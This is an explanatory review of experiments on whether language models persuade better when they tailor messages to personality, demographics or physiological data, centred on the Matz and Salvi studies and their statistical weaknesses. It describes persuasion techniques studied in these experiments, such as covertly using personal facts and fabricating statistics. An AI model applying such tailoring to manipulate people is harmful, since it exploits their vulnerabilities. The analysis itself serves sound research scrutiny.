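# Does Personalization Make AI More Persuasive? Matz, Salvi and the Null Results

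## What personalized persuasion is and how to test it

Personalized persuasion means fitting a message to what the sender knows about its recipient to make it more convincing. Salespeople and canvassers have always done this face to face. Political campaigns do it at a distance through microtargeting, which means aiming different messages at individuals or narrow groups of voters. The alternative is a generic message, written to persuade anyone without using information about the reader.

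Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived an old dispute about how well personalized persuasion works. The case for it is that people differ in which arguments persuade them, and a model can write a new argument in seconds for almost nothing. A sender who knows something about each person should therefore persuade more people by tailoring the argument to each of them than by sending everyone the same message. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that people rated ChatGPT's messages more highly when the messages suited their personality. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had demographic information about its opponent. Several other experiments found little or no gain. How far these results conflict depends a good deal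 on which conditions each experiment compared.

### Profiling the person and writing the message

Personalization takes two steps. The sender has to learn something about the recipient, and then has to write a message to suit.

For the first step, psychologists often use the Big Five, the standard model of personality. It scores people on openness (a taste for novelty over convention), conscientiousness (self-discipline and order), extraversion (how much they seek company and excitement), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). These traits are usually measured with a questionnaire, which no advertiser can ask millions of people to fill in.

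Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, got around this with Facebook Likes. A database called myPersonality held the Likes and questionnaire scores of millions of users, which let the researchers calculate the average personality of the people who liked a given page. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. Facebook did not let advertisers target users by personality, but it let them target by Likes, which served as a substitute. Each person's profile rested on a single Like, so it was crude but easy to obtain.

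Writing tailored messages remained expensive. In the first of Matz and colleagues' experiments, ten ads served an audience of more than three million women, and each ad was tailored only to introverts or to extraverts. Dividing the audience more finely would have required more copy.

Researchers expected language models to remove this cost. In announcing a study by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, the University of Oxford (2024) gave the example of a 28-year-old liberal, non-religious woman with a degree and a 61-year-old religious, conservative man who finished his education at high school. A model connected to a database of personal details could send them quite different messages without a human writing either one. Simchon and colleagues, in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), warned of a "manipulation machine" in which software would infer people's personalities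 from the text they read and a generative model would write messages targeting their vulnerabilities, all without human input.

All of this concerns cost. Whether a tailored message persuades better than a good generic one is a separate question, which depends on how people differ.

### Which differences make tailoring pay

People differ in susceptibility, meaning that some are easier to persuade than others, whatever the message. They may also differ in which message works best on them, and only this second difference gives a sender a reason to tailor messages.

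Let t(m,x) be the effect of message m on person x, that is, how far m shifts x's view compared with no message at all. Write E for the average over people. A sender with one message for everybody does best to pick the message with the highest average effect. A sender who could give each person whatever works best on that person would do at least as well. The difference between them is the largest possible gain from personalization:

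E[max over m of t(m,x)] − max over m of E[t(m,x)]

This quantity cannot be negative, because a sender who can choose a message for each person can also send everyone the same one. It is zero whenever one message is best, or tied for best, for everyone. It is also an upper limit, since it assumes the sender knows exactly what works on whom.

Take two groups of equal size and three messages, with effects in points on some opinion scale:

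| Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose first that only messages A and B exist. Matched messages (A for group 1, B for group 2) move people 6 points on average, and mismatched messages move them 2. The matching effect is the difference between the two, 4 points. The gain from personalization is only 2 points, because either message sent to everybody would move people 4 points on average.

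If a third, generic message, C, moves both groups 6 points, the matching effect is still 4, because A and B haven't changed. But the gain from personalization is zero, because sending C to everyone works just as well. An experimenter who tested only A and B would find a large, real effect but wouldn't learn whether tailoring beats a good generic message.

Tailoring can also persuade less than sending everyone the same message. If C were weaker and moved everyone 5 points, perfect tailoring would beat it by 1 point. But a sender who puts a fraction p of people in the wrong group would average 6 − 4p, which is below 5 when p is more than a quarter. A language model with an accurate profile can fail in much the same way if it writes to a stereotype of the group.

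Differences in susceptibility alone don't make tailoring useful. Suppose message D moves the first group 9 points and the second 3, while a weaker message moves them 6 and 2. The first group is three times as easy to persuade, but D is the better message for both, so sending D to everyone averages 6 points and tailoring adds nothing. Knowing who is susceptible would help a campaign that can afford to reach only some voters choose whom to contact, but not what to write.

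Studies often blur these comparisons. Carrella and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, studied the "persuasive advantage" in their title by comparing ads that matched a person's openness with ads that mismatched it. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance*, argue that studies commonly confound the benefit of matching a message with the harm of mismatching it. In their experiments with political appeals, an appeal to conservative values reduced persuasion among liberals more than an appeal to liberal values increased it.

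The remedy is to include a generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts did so in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), where GPT-4 wrote messages tailored to a person's true attributes, messages tailored to false ones, and generic messages. The messages tailored to true attributes had no advantage over the generic ones. The formula subtracts the effect of the best generic message available, so an experimenter who uses a weaker one will overstate the gain from personalization.

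### What counts as being persuaded

Experiments in this field measure at least four different things.

The easiest measure to collect is perceived persuasiveness, a recipient's own rating of how convincing a message is. In the studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated each of ten Facebook-format ads on six items, from 1 to 5. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at r = 0.41. A correlation of that size leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. People may well rate an ad highly because it sounds like them, without changing their opinion.

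Stated intentions are what people say they would do, such as how they would vote or, in the 2024 ChatGPT studies, how much they would pay for an iPhone. They don't have to follow through. Attitude change is a shift in stated opinion, which researchers measure by comparing opinions before and after the message or against a control group. Argyle and colleagues measured both attitudes and intended votes in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), and found no evidence that customized messages changed either more than a single generic message did.

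Behaviour is harder to observe but usually closer to what the sender wants. Different behaviours can still give different results. In the first Facebook experiment of 2017, for example, matching an ad to the viewer's personality raised purchases but left clicks unchanged.

### The dispute before language models

That experiment advertised a beauty retailer. Women who saw a matched ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. In a second experiment, for a crossword app, matching on openness multiplied clicks by 1.38 and installs by 1.31. Matz and colleagues also published the counts behind these ratios, which makes it possible to compare matching with showing everyone the better single ad. With audiences of equal size, matched beauty ads brought about 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women and mismatched ones 9.8, but showing everyone the introverts' ad would have brought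 13.6. Matching therefore gains about 11% over the better single ad, rather than 54%. For the crossword app it gains nothing, because the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad in both audiences. Only the third experiment compared a tailored ad with a company's standard ad. The tailored version raised the odds of an install by 15%, in a single, mostly introverted audience.

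Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's algorithms help decide which users see which ad, so the people who saw matched and mismatched ads may have differed from the start. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such algorithms can threaten field studies but thought them very unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The general concern persists in the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), which describes research showing that platforms' comparisons of two ads do not support causal conclusions the way a randomized experiment does.

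Political scientists had their own reasons for doubt. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reported 59 randomized experiments with 34,000 people and 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, an ad moved a candidate's favorability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points. Effects varied little with the viewer's party, the kind of ad or the stage of the campaign, which leaves little room for tailoring to help. However, the surveys did not measure personality or moral values, and variation that is small in absolute terms can still be large relative to an average of 0.05 points.

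Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) directly compared targeted ads with the best single ad. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they tested video ads about an immigration bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people, then used the results to train a model that picked ads for over 5,000 more. Picking ads by one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using more traits, up to four, added no further benefit. The advantage varied considerably between the two issues and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

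*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) provides the widest evidence, a meta-analysis of 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. It covers messages matched to motives, values and similar traits, but not people's ratings of the messages themselves. It also excludes the 2017 Facebook experiments, partly because their samples were enormous and partly because the uneven numbers of people seeing each ad suggested a lack of randomization. The average effect of matching was r = .20, which is small to moderate. The effect was .30 against messages that conflicted with people's motives, .28 against other mismatched messages and .17 against generic ones, so matching still helps when the comparison is fair, but by less. The main estimates by outcome were .21 for attitudes, .19 for intentions, .18 for observed behaviour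 and .08 for self-reported behaviour. Results varied so widely that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues would expect a new effect to fall anywhere between −.38 and .66. Earlier meta-analyses, mostly of messages matched to demographics or health beliefs, had generally found averages below .10.

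## Matz and colleagues: ChatGPT messages matched to personality

By 2024 there was good evidence that matching can work, but people had needed to write most of the messages. Sandra Matz and five colleagues tested whether a language model could write them instead. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports four studies, divided into seven sub-studies, with 1,788 participants from the survey site Prolific. The messages advertised iPhones, Nike sneakers and a weekend in Rome, urged people to exercise, and argued for action on climate change. The first six sub-studies measured a matching effect by comparing messages tailored to different traits, and only the last compared tailored messages with generic ones.

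### Ads for opposite personalities

Study 1 used short prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The version for introverts described the person as "reserved and quiet". GPT-3, a predecessor of the ChatGPT models, wrote a pair of ads like this for each of four Big Five traits. Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism because they expected a calm, reassuring ad to appeal to anxious and relaxed people alike. Participants compared the two ads in each pair on an 11-point scale, with one ad at each end, and then filled in a 30-item personality questionnaire.

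Study 1a had 120 participants and Study 1b had 471. Study 2 repeated the exercise with sneaker ads and 192 people. The table gives standardized coefficients, so 0.40 for extraversion means that someone one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the extraverted ad by 0.40 standard deviations more.

| Trait | iPhone, Study 1a | iPhone, Study 1b | Sneakers, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
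| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Matching messages to people's agreeableness never made them more persuasive. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may be easier to persuade in general, or that the ads didn't mention the altruism and harmony such people care about. Openness and extraversion are the easiest traits to observe in others, so a model's training data may have included more text about them. The studies did not test any of these after-the-fact explanations.

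Study 1b also tested whether disclosure changed the matching effect. One group learned nothing about where the ads came from, a second learned that GPT-3 had written them, and a third learned that GPT-3 had also tailored them to different personalities. The effect did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only about 157 people in each, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

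The coefficient here can be positive even when both groups prefer the same ad. Suppose extraverts average 9 on the 11-point scale, where 11 is the extraverted ad, and introverts average 7. Both groups prefer the extraverted ad, so an advertiser should show it to everyone.

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) found something similar in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, which used the same kind of prompt and scale with GPT-4 and Chinese participants. Participants overall preferred the extraverted ad for a music festival, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. The largest difference between high and low scorers on any trait in that experiment was 0.68, so the less extraverted half very probably preferred the extraverted ad too. Xu and colleagues call this a topic stereotype, meaning that people share an idea of how a festival ad should sound.

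They also found that the effect of matching depended on the prompt. In their first experiment, with ads for smartwatches and flu vaccination, only one of four combinations of trait and topic showed a matching effect. The model had changed the argument along with the tone. Its smartwatch ad for open people praised "a timepiece of art", while the ad for conventional people listed health data, calls and payments. When the prompt specified which features every ad had to mention, matching effects appeared in nearly all conditions, at 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. None of these experiments compared the matched ads with a generic one.

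### Exercise and climate change

The rest of Study 2 matched messages to characteristics outside the Big Five. Matz and colleagues matched the exercise messages to regulatory focus, which is whether a person pursues goals mainly by seeking gains or by avoiding losses. The matching effect was small (0.12) and not significant.

For climate change, the researchers used moral foundations, five concerns on which people base judgments of right and wrong: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. ChatGPT wrote one speech for each. The loyalty speech was about standing up for the people and places one loves, and the fairness speech was about the harm to poor communities and people of color. Participants divided 100 points among the five speeches based on how persuasive they found each one. People who scored higher on fairness gave more points to the fairness speech (0.25), and the same held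 for authority (0.22) and loyalty (0.17), but not for care or purity. More liberal participants gave more points to the care and fairness speeches combined (0.22). That result may matter more in practice, because a campaign can learn someone's politics far more easily than their moral foundations.

Matz and colleagues chose these relative scales to remove differences in how much people already liked iPhones or climate policy. But the scales cannot show whether a message persuaded anyone, because a participant who found all five speeches unpersuasive still had 100 points to divide among them.

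### One message at a time

In Study 3, people rated messages one at a time and also said how much they would pay. The 192 participants in Study 3a saw four iPhone ads, each matched to the high end of a different trait. More extraverted people rated the extraverted ad higher (0.35), and more open people rated the openness ad higher (0.24). For each standard deviation of extraversion, people said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted ad. The equivalent increase for openness was $19, which was not significant. In Study 3b, 196 people read the climate speeches and said how much they would donate to each politician, up to $100. Each standard deviation of liberalism was associated with a shift of about $2 in intended donations toward the politicians with liberal-leaning speeches.

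Participants in both studies still saw every version, so they could compare them. Study 3c removed this possibility by showing each of 320 people only one iPhone ad, either extraverted or introverted, and one climate speech, based on either fairness or loyalty. Matz and colleagues preregistered the study, committing to a design and analysis before collecting data. Ratings again showed a matching effect, of 0.25 for the phone and 0.23 for the speech. Willingness to pay showed no significant matching effect, with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.08. In general, extraverts offered more for the iPhone and liberals offered more to the politicians.

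Matz and colleagues reply that effects on behavior are usually smaller than effects on ratings, and that a larger sample or repeated exposure might reveal an effect on spending. This is possible, since the estimates were imprecise. But the best-controlled of the matching studies still showed an effect only on how persuasive people said a message was.

### The comparison with generic ads

For Study 4, the researchers invited back people whose personality scores they already had, and 297 stayed in the final sample. For each person, they picked whichever of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion was furthest from average and asked ChatGPT for an ad tailored to it. The Rome prompt named the trait, as in "low on the Big Five personality trait of Conscientiousness". The sneaker prompt described the trait instead, so low conscientiousness became "disorganized and careless". The generic prompt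 for Rome was "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". ChatGPT produced five generic ads for each product, and each participant saw one of them at random.

Everyone rated both a tailored and a generic ad for each product, in random order. This allows one analysis that uses only the ad each person saw first and another that compares each person's two ratings.

| Gain of the tailored ad over the generic one | First ad only | Both ads |
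|---|---|---|
| Rome, rating (1 to 7) | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Rome, willingness to pay (up to $2,000) | $117 | $58 |
| Sneakers, rating (1 to 7) | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Sneakers, willingness to pay (up to $150) | $5 (not significant) | $2 (not significant) |

The Rome result is the paper's best evidence for a gain from personalization, but the $117 is a very rough estimate. The standardized effect is 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.47, and the dollar figure is half as large in the second analysis. Matz and colleagues suggest that the trip and the shoes gave different results because a trip offers more to tailor and because people take more care over expensive purchases. The paper tested only one product of each kind, so it can't show whether either explanation is right.

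The generic ads were also a fairly weak comparison. The researchers didn't pick the best of the five or ask ChatGPT for the most persuasive ad it could write. And because Study 4 had no mismatched ads, it can't distinguish the benefit of matching an ad to the reader from that of giving it any angle at all. For example, an ad about wandering Rome without a plan might beat a bland one even among people who love planning.

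In the abstract, Matz and colleagues write that ChatGPT's personalized messages "exhibit significantly more influence than non-personalized messages". They say this held for consumer marketing and political appeals, and for personality, ideology and moral foundations. Study 4 supports the claim for one of two products. No study compared a tailored political appeal with a generic one, or tested ideology or moral foundations against a generic message. The paper's overall count has the same problem. Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant, but only four of the 33 come from Study 4. The broader reading persists in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about later work by Matz and her co-author Jacob Teeny, which describes the common theme of this research as individualized messages beating generic ones.

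Matz and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the effect comes from matched messages helping and how much from mismatched ones doing harm, and they ask for replications of Study 4. They also note that every outcome was self-reported and that they never compared ChatGPT with professional writers.

They still regard their estimates as conservative, because the prompts were minimal, the traits were broad, the personality scores in Study 4 were months old, and newer models would presumably write better ads. These are fair points, but richer profiles weren't an easy improvement. When the researchers gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a sentence for each rather than an ad for the whole person. The old scores also correlated at 0.88 on average with new ones, so the profiles were probably much better than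 an advertiser could infer from someone's online activity.

### Political ads matched to openness

Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky published a similar set of studies a month earlier. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* they worked with a single trait, openness, and with political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. A separate language model scored how much each ad would appeal to open people. The researchers then calculated the mismatch between each person and each ad:

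mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

where z is the number of standard deviations from the average. If matching works, ratings should fall as mismatch grows. With the original ads they did, by 0.07 points per unit of mismatch in a first sample of 440 people and by 0.08 in a second of about 800.

Simchon and colleagues next had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated each model's ads. The coefficient was −0.01 for GPT-3 (not significant) and −0.03 for ChatGPT (significant). The matching effect was weaker for these ads than for ads that campaigns had already run, perhaps because the campaign ads differed in subject as well as style. The researchers departed from their preregistered analysis, which sorted ads into two categories, but report that it gave broadly similar results.

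Simchon and colleagues accept that these effects are small but argue that they add up. In a simulation of 100,000 people, moving from the median mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people, and moving from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more. The simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale, which is a much weaker outcome than changing their vote. It also assumes perfect matching, and it compares matched ads with mismatched ones. They call the alternative "nonpersonalized" in their abstract, but none of their studies had a generic control. Even the lower figure looks high for ChatGPT. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, a coefficient of −0.03 would mean that at most about 1,200 more people rate the ad above the midpoint.

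### Mismatched messages and real donations

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5 with human copywriters. They showed 400 people one-line ads for a fictional phone, written for either open or neurotic readers. When participants later chose among all four ads, they split almost evenly, with 51.1% choosing one of the model's two ads and 48.9% choosing a human-written one. The model's openness ad scored 4.14 out of 5 among open people and 3.71 among everyone else. Its neuroticism ad did no better among neurotic people than among others. This study had no generic ad either, and the openness result compares two groups of people looking at the same ad, so the difference may only reflect that open people like new phones more.

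*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used a fuller design to test appeals for cancer charities. GPT-4.5 and human writers each produced generic posts and posts tailored to a reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants saw generic posts, posts that fitted them, and "falsely personalized" posts written for someone of a different age group, the other gender, and opposite politics and religiosity. They could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus, so the study measured behavior, though the stakes were very low.

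Falsely personalized posts raised less than correctly personalized ones in both experiments, which had 658 and 642 participants. Correctly personalized posts raised more than generic ones only in the second experiment, where they raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. Caffier and colleagues conclude that false personalization consistently underperformed, but in the second experiment it raised practically as much as no personalization.

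They attribute the better result in the second experiment to its human writers, who were addressing people like themselves. The model's posts were the same in both experiments. The donation figures pool human and AI posts, so they are weak evidence that the model's tailoring raised more money. Ratings of the model's posts are easier to interpret. In the second experiment they averaged 4.93 out of 7 for personalized posts, 4.94 for generic ones and 4.55 for falsely personalized ones. The matching effect was therefore 0.38 points, but personalized posts did no better than generic ones.

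Ratings can also fail to predict behavior. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran AI-written ads for a travel article on Meta's platforms and showed the same ads to 800 people in surveys. Men, women and young adults in the surveys most often chose the generic version as the most appealing, but on the platform no version did significantly better with these groups. Older adults thought people like them would prefer an ad whose tone was adapted to their age, but that version significantly reduced engagement among older users when it ran live. The live comparison is open to the objection about ad-delivery algorithms that Eckles and colleagues raised against the 2017 experiments.

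## Salvi and colleagues: debates in which GPT-4 knew its opponent's demographics

A language model in a conversation can respond to what the other person says, which gives it more chances than a fixed ad to use information about them. Francesco Salvi and three colleagues tested this by having people debate either GPT-4 or another person. In some of the debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant.

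The 2024 preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, had 820 participants. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.7% higher odds than human debaters of bringing people closer to its side. The figure was 81.2% in the journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which had 900 participants.

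### How the debates worked

The participants were US adults from Prolific, and each took part in one debate. They first filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The platform then randomly gave each person a human or GPT-4 opponent, with or without access to those six facts. This produced four kinds of debate, with 150 of each.

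The platform also drew one of 30 topics at random, such as whether to keep the penny or whether colleges should consider race in admissions. The researchers had sorted the topics into three groups of ten by how strong people's opinions on them were in an earlier survey.

Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

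GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. In the personalized debates, its prompt listed the six facts, marked political orientation as important, and instructed it to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing, without ever mentioning the facts. In the personalized human debates, one of the two people saw the other's survey answers.

To measure persuasion, Salvi and colleagues flipped the ratings of everyone who had argued in favor, so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. If someone argued for school uniforms and their rating fell from 4 to 3, their flipped score moved from 2 to 3, one point toward the opponent.

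Because the study assigned sides at random, many people had to argue against their own view. If a supporter of school uniforms had to oppose them, moving toward the opponent's position meant supporting uniforms more strongly. The outcome therefore counts some people whose existing opinion grew stronger, along with people who changed their minds.

### The comparison with human opponents

All the main results use ordinary debates between two humans as the baseline. The statistical model compares people who started with the same opinion on their odds of finishing above any given point on the flipped scale.

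| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant. An increase in odds sounds larger than the matching increase in probability. Suppose a quarter of the people who debate a human end up on the opponent's side, or odds of 1 to 3. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.604 to 1, so about 38% would end up there.

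Salvi and colleagues also converted the odds ratio into a percentage:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

Suppose two people start with the same opinion, and one debates personalized GPT-4 while the other debates a human. If they finish with different opinions, the one who debated GPT-4 will be closer to their opponent's side about 64.4% of the time. If the two opponents were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50%. The conversion from the odds ratio is exact only when the outcome has two possible values. On a five-point scale, with answers spread roughly as they were in the preprint, the same odds ratio gives about 62%, and about a quarter of pairs finish with the same opinion.

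Springer Nature's press release, published on the science news site Scimex as *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, got this right in its first sentence but later stated that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". That figure is GPT-4's share of wins, not a measure of how much more persuasive it was.

The result also can't sensibly be expressed as a percentage of human persuasiveness. In the preprint, people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while those who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points closer. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they wrote their own arguments before reading the other side's.

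The gap between those two averages is 0.36 points, and a simple linear regression in the journal article gives the same estimate, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.60. More than half of GPT-4's advantage came from avoiding the backlash that human debaters produced. Individuals varied so much that the 0.14-point movement toward GPT-4 can't be distinguished from no movement.

### What the six facts added

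The headline comparison changes both the opponent and the information the opponent has. Comparing GPT-4 with the demographic facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the gain from personalization. Dividing their odds ratios, 1.812 / 1.219, gives about 1.49, so the facts raised the odds of higher agreement by about 49%.

Because of a calculation error, the preprint and the original article both reported a P value of 0.04 for this difference, just inside the usual threshold for significance. In an *Author Correction* of September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reran the analysis and got an increase of 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07. They removed the claim that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperforms the plain version, and now caution that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 any further advantage.

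The evidence was already weak at P = 0.04. The estimated difference is smaller than the one against humans, and the comparison involves fewer people. Each GPT-4 condition supplied 150 participants, while the ordinary human debates supplied 300, because both debaters counted. The resulting interval includes both no gain and a doubling of the odds. Personalized GPT-4 beat humans significantly and plain GPT-4 didn't, but this doesn't show that the demographic facts made the difference. One result can fall just inside the significance threshold and another outside it without the two differing reliably.

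*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) makes a similar mistake when it summarizes the experiment as showing that language models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. That figure is the advantage of GPT-4 with demographics over human debaters, and its advantage over GPT-4 without them is much smaller.

The plain prompt also left out the instruction to be persuasive, which appeared only in the paragraph with the personal facts. It asked GPT-4 only to argue its side concisely and respond to the other person's points. (The human debaters knew that their goal was to be as persuasive as possible.) Some of the 49% could therefore come from telling GPT-4 to persuade, whether or not it used the facts. A better control would have given plain GPT-4 the same instruction. Another option was to supply false facts, as Hackenburg and Margetts did in their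 experiment with written messages.

Salvi and colleagues still maintain that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The point estimates are consistent with this, since the information seemed to help GPT-4 and slightly hurt the humans. But the human debaters had to read the information and work out how to use it in the same few minutes they had for writing. The preregistration also listed the condition in which humans received personal information as an optional extra, to be run on some topics if resources allowed. The researchers eventually ran it on all 30 topics, and only 110 of its 150 debates were in the preprint.

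### How personalization might have worked

Knowing its opponent's demographics did not visibly change GPT-4's style, even if it helped GPT-4 persuade. Salvi and colleagues used software to count pronouns and emotional words and to score how analytical and easy to read each text was. GPT-4's arguments were more analytical than the humans' and harder to read, but its scores on all of these measures were very similar with and without the demographic information.

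The researchers suggest that GPT-4 raised different issues with different opponents. For instance, a model arguing for a basic income might talk to a conservative about cutting bureaucracy and to a liberal about poverty. The two arguments could score the same on pronouns and reading ease, so the text analysis neither supports this idea nor counts against it, and Salvi and colleagues call the mechanism an open question. Since the correction, it is also uncertain whether there is a difference to explain.

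The advantage over humans has two other possible explanations. One is that it may be easier to concede a point to a machine. Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, and people who believed they had faced an AI agreed more with their opponent. But after adjusting for what people believed, personalized GPT-4 still had 70.2% higher odds than human debaters. The other is that humans argued badly because they often had to defend positions they didn't hold. When Salvi and colleagues kept only opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion, the estimate rose to 122.8%, though with an interval from 6.2% to 367.3%.

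On the topics with the strongest opinions, personalized GPT-4's advantage over humans was 64.2% and not significant (P = 0.14). But each topic group had only 50 debates per condition, and an estimate that large doesn't suggest there was no effect. In the analysis the researchers had originally planned, which left out the personalized human debates, the advantage was significant in all three topic groups. The results therefore don't clearly support the reading in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), which cites the study as showing that personalization works for weak and moderate opinions but not for strong ones.

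The groups are also odd. Abortion and the death penalty were in the group with the weakest opinions, and school uniforms were in the group with the strongest. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the grouping correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

### Later experiments with dialogue

Salvi and colleagues found it remarkable that six facts and a simple prompt had worked so well. They predicted that better prompts or richer information, such as personality traits or moral values, would probably produce stronger effects. Three later experiments gave models different kinds of information, with mixed results.

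Timm and colleagues added Big Five personality scores to the information the model received about each person, which also included age, gender, profession, education and the country where they had lived longest. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and cheaper. Each of the 33 participants had four debates and read two written arguments, all on different topics. Participants always defended the side they already favored, so moving toward the model meant moderating or changing their opinion.

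After an ordinary debate, people moved 0.78 points toward the model's position on a seven-point scale. When the model had their profile, they moved only 0.48 points. Timm and colleagues noticed that much of the text in the personalized replies empathized with the person or restated their opinion, which left less room for facts. Debates with made-up statistics but no personalization moved people 0.82 points. The most persuasive version, at 1.15 points, added personalization and had several copies of the model plan each reply together, so either addition could explain the difference. Each estimate has a margin of error of nearly half a point, so the experiment is too small even to rank the four types of debate.

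Yazan and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 407 people in the UK and the newer GPT-5.4. They invented a flood-barrier project for a fictional city so that nobody would already have an opinion on it. Participants read experts' advice to set aside a budget for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

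The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. For half the participants, it explained them using the person's job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization. Half also got a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell in each group.

| | Not contextualized | Contextualized |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
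| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. With a neutral tone, contextualization reduced the shift by 7.6 points after adjusting for differences between participants (P = 0.025). With a warm tone, it appeared to increase the shift, but not significantly. Averaged over both tones, contextualization reduced the shift by 1.7 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase. This is fairly good evidence against a large gain from tailoring, and weaker evidence that tailoring generally makes the assistant less persuasive. Decisions barely differed between groups. In each group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

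These results don't directly contradict the debate findings. Yazan and colleagues held the arguments fixed and tailored only how the assistant explained them, so their experiment could not detect a benefit from choosing different issues for different people. Their assistant also announced that it was using the person's background, which GPT-4 was instructed not to do in the debates. The contextualized answers were about 21 words longer, and the researchers suggest that the extra analogies may have diluted the arguments.

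The most favorable result comes from *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which tried adapting to a person's physical reactions during the conversation. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of these, the model received data on their heart rate and pupil size with every reply. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

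Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot on a seven-point scale when it had the data (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved toward it in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. After the disclosure, the advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. The drop could be a reaction to the disclosure or an effect of time, because the disclosed conversations always came last.

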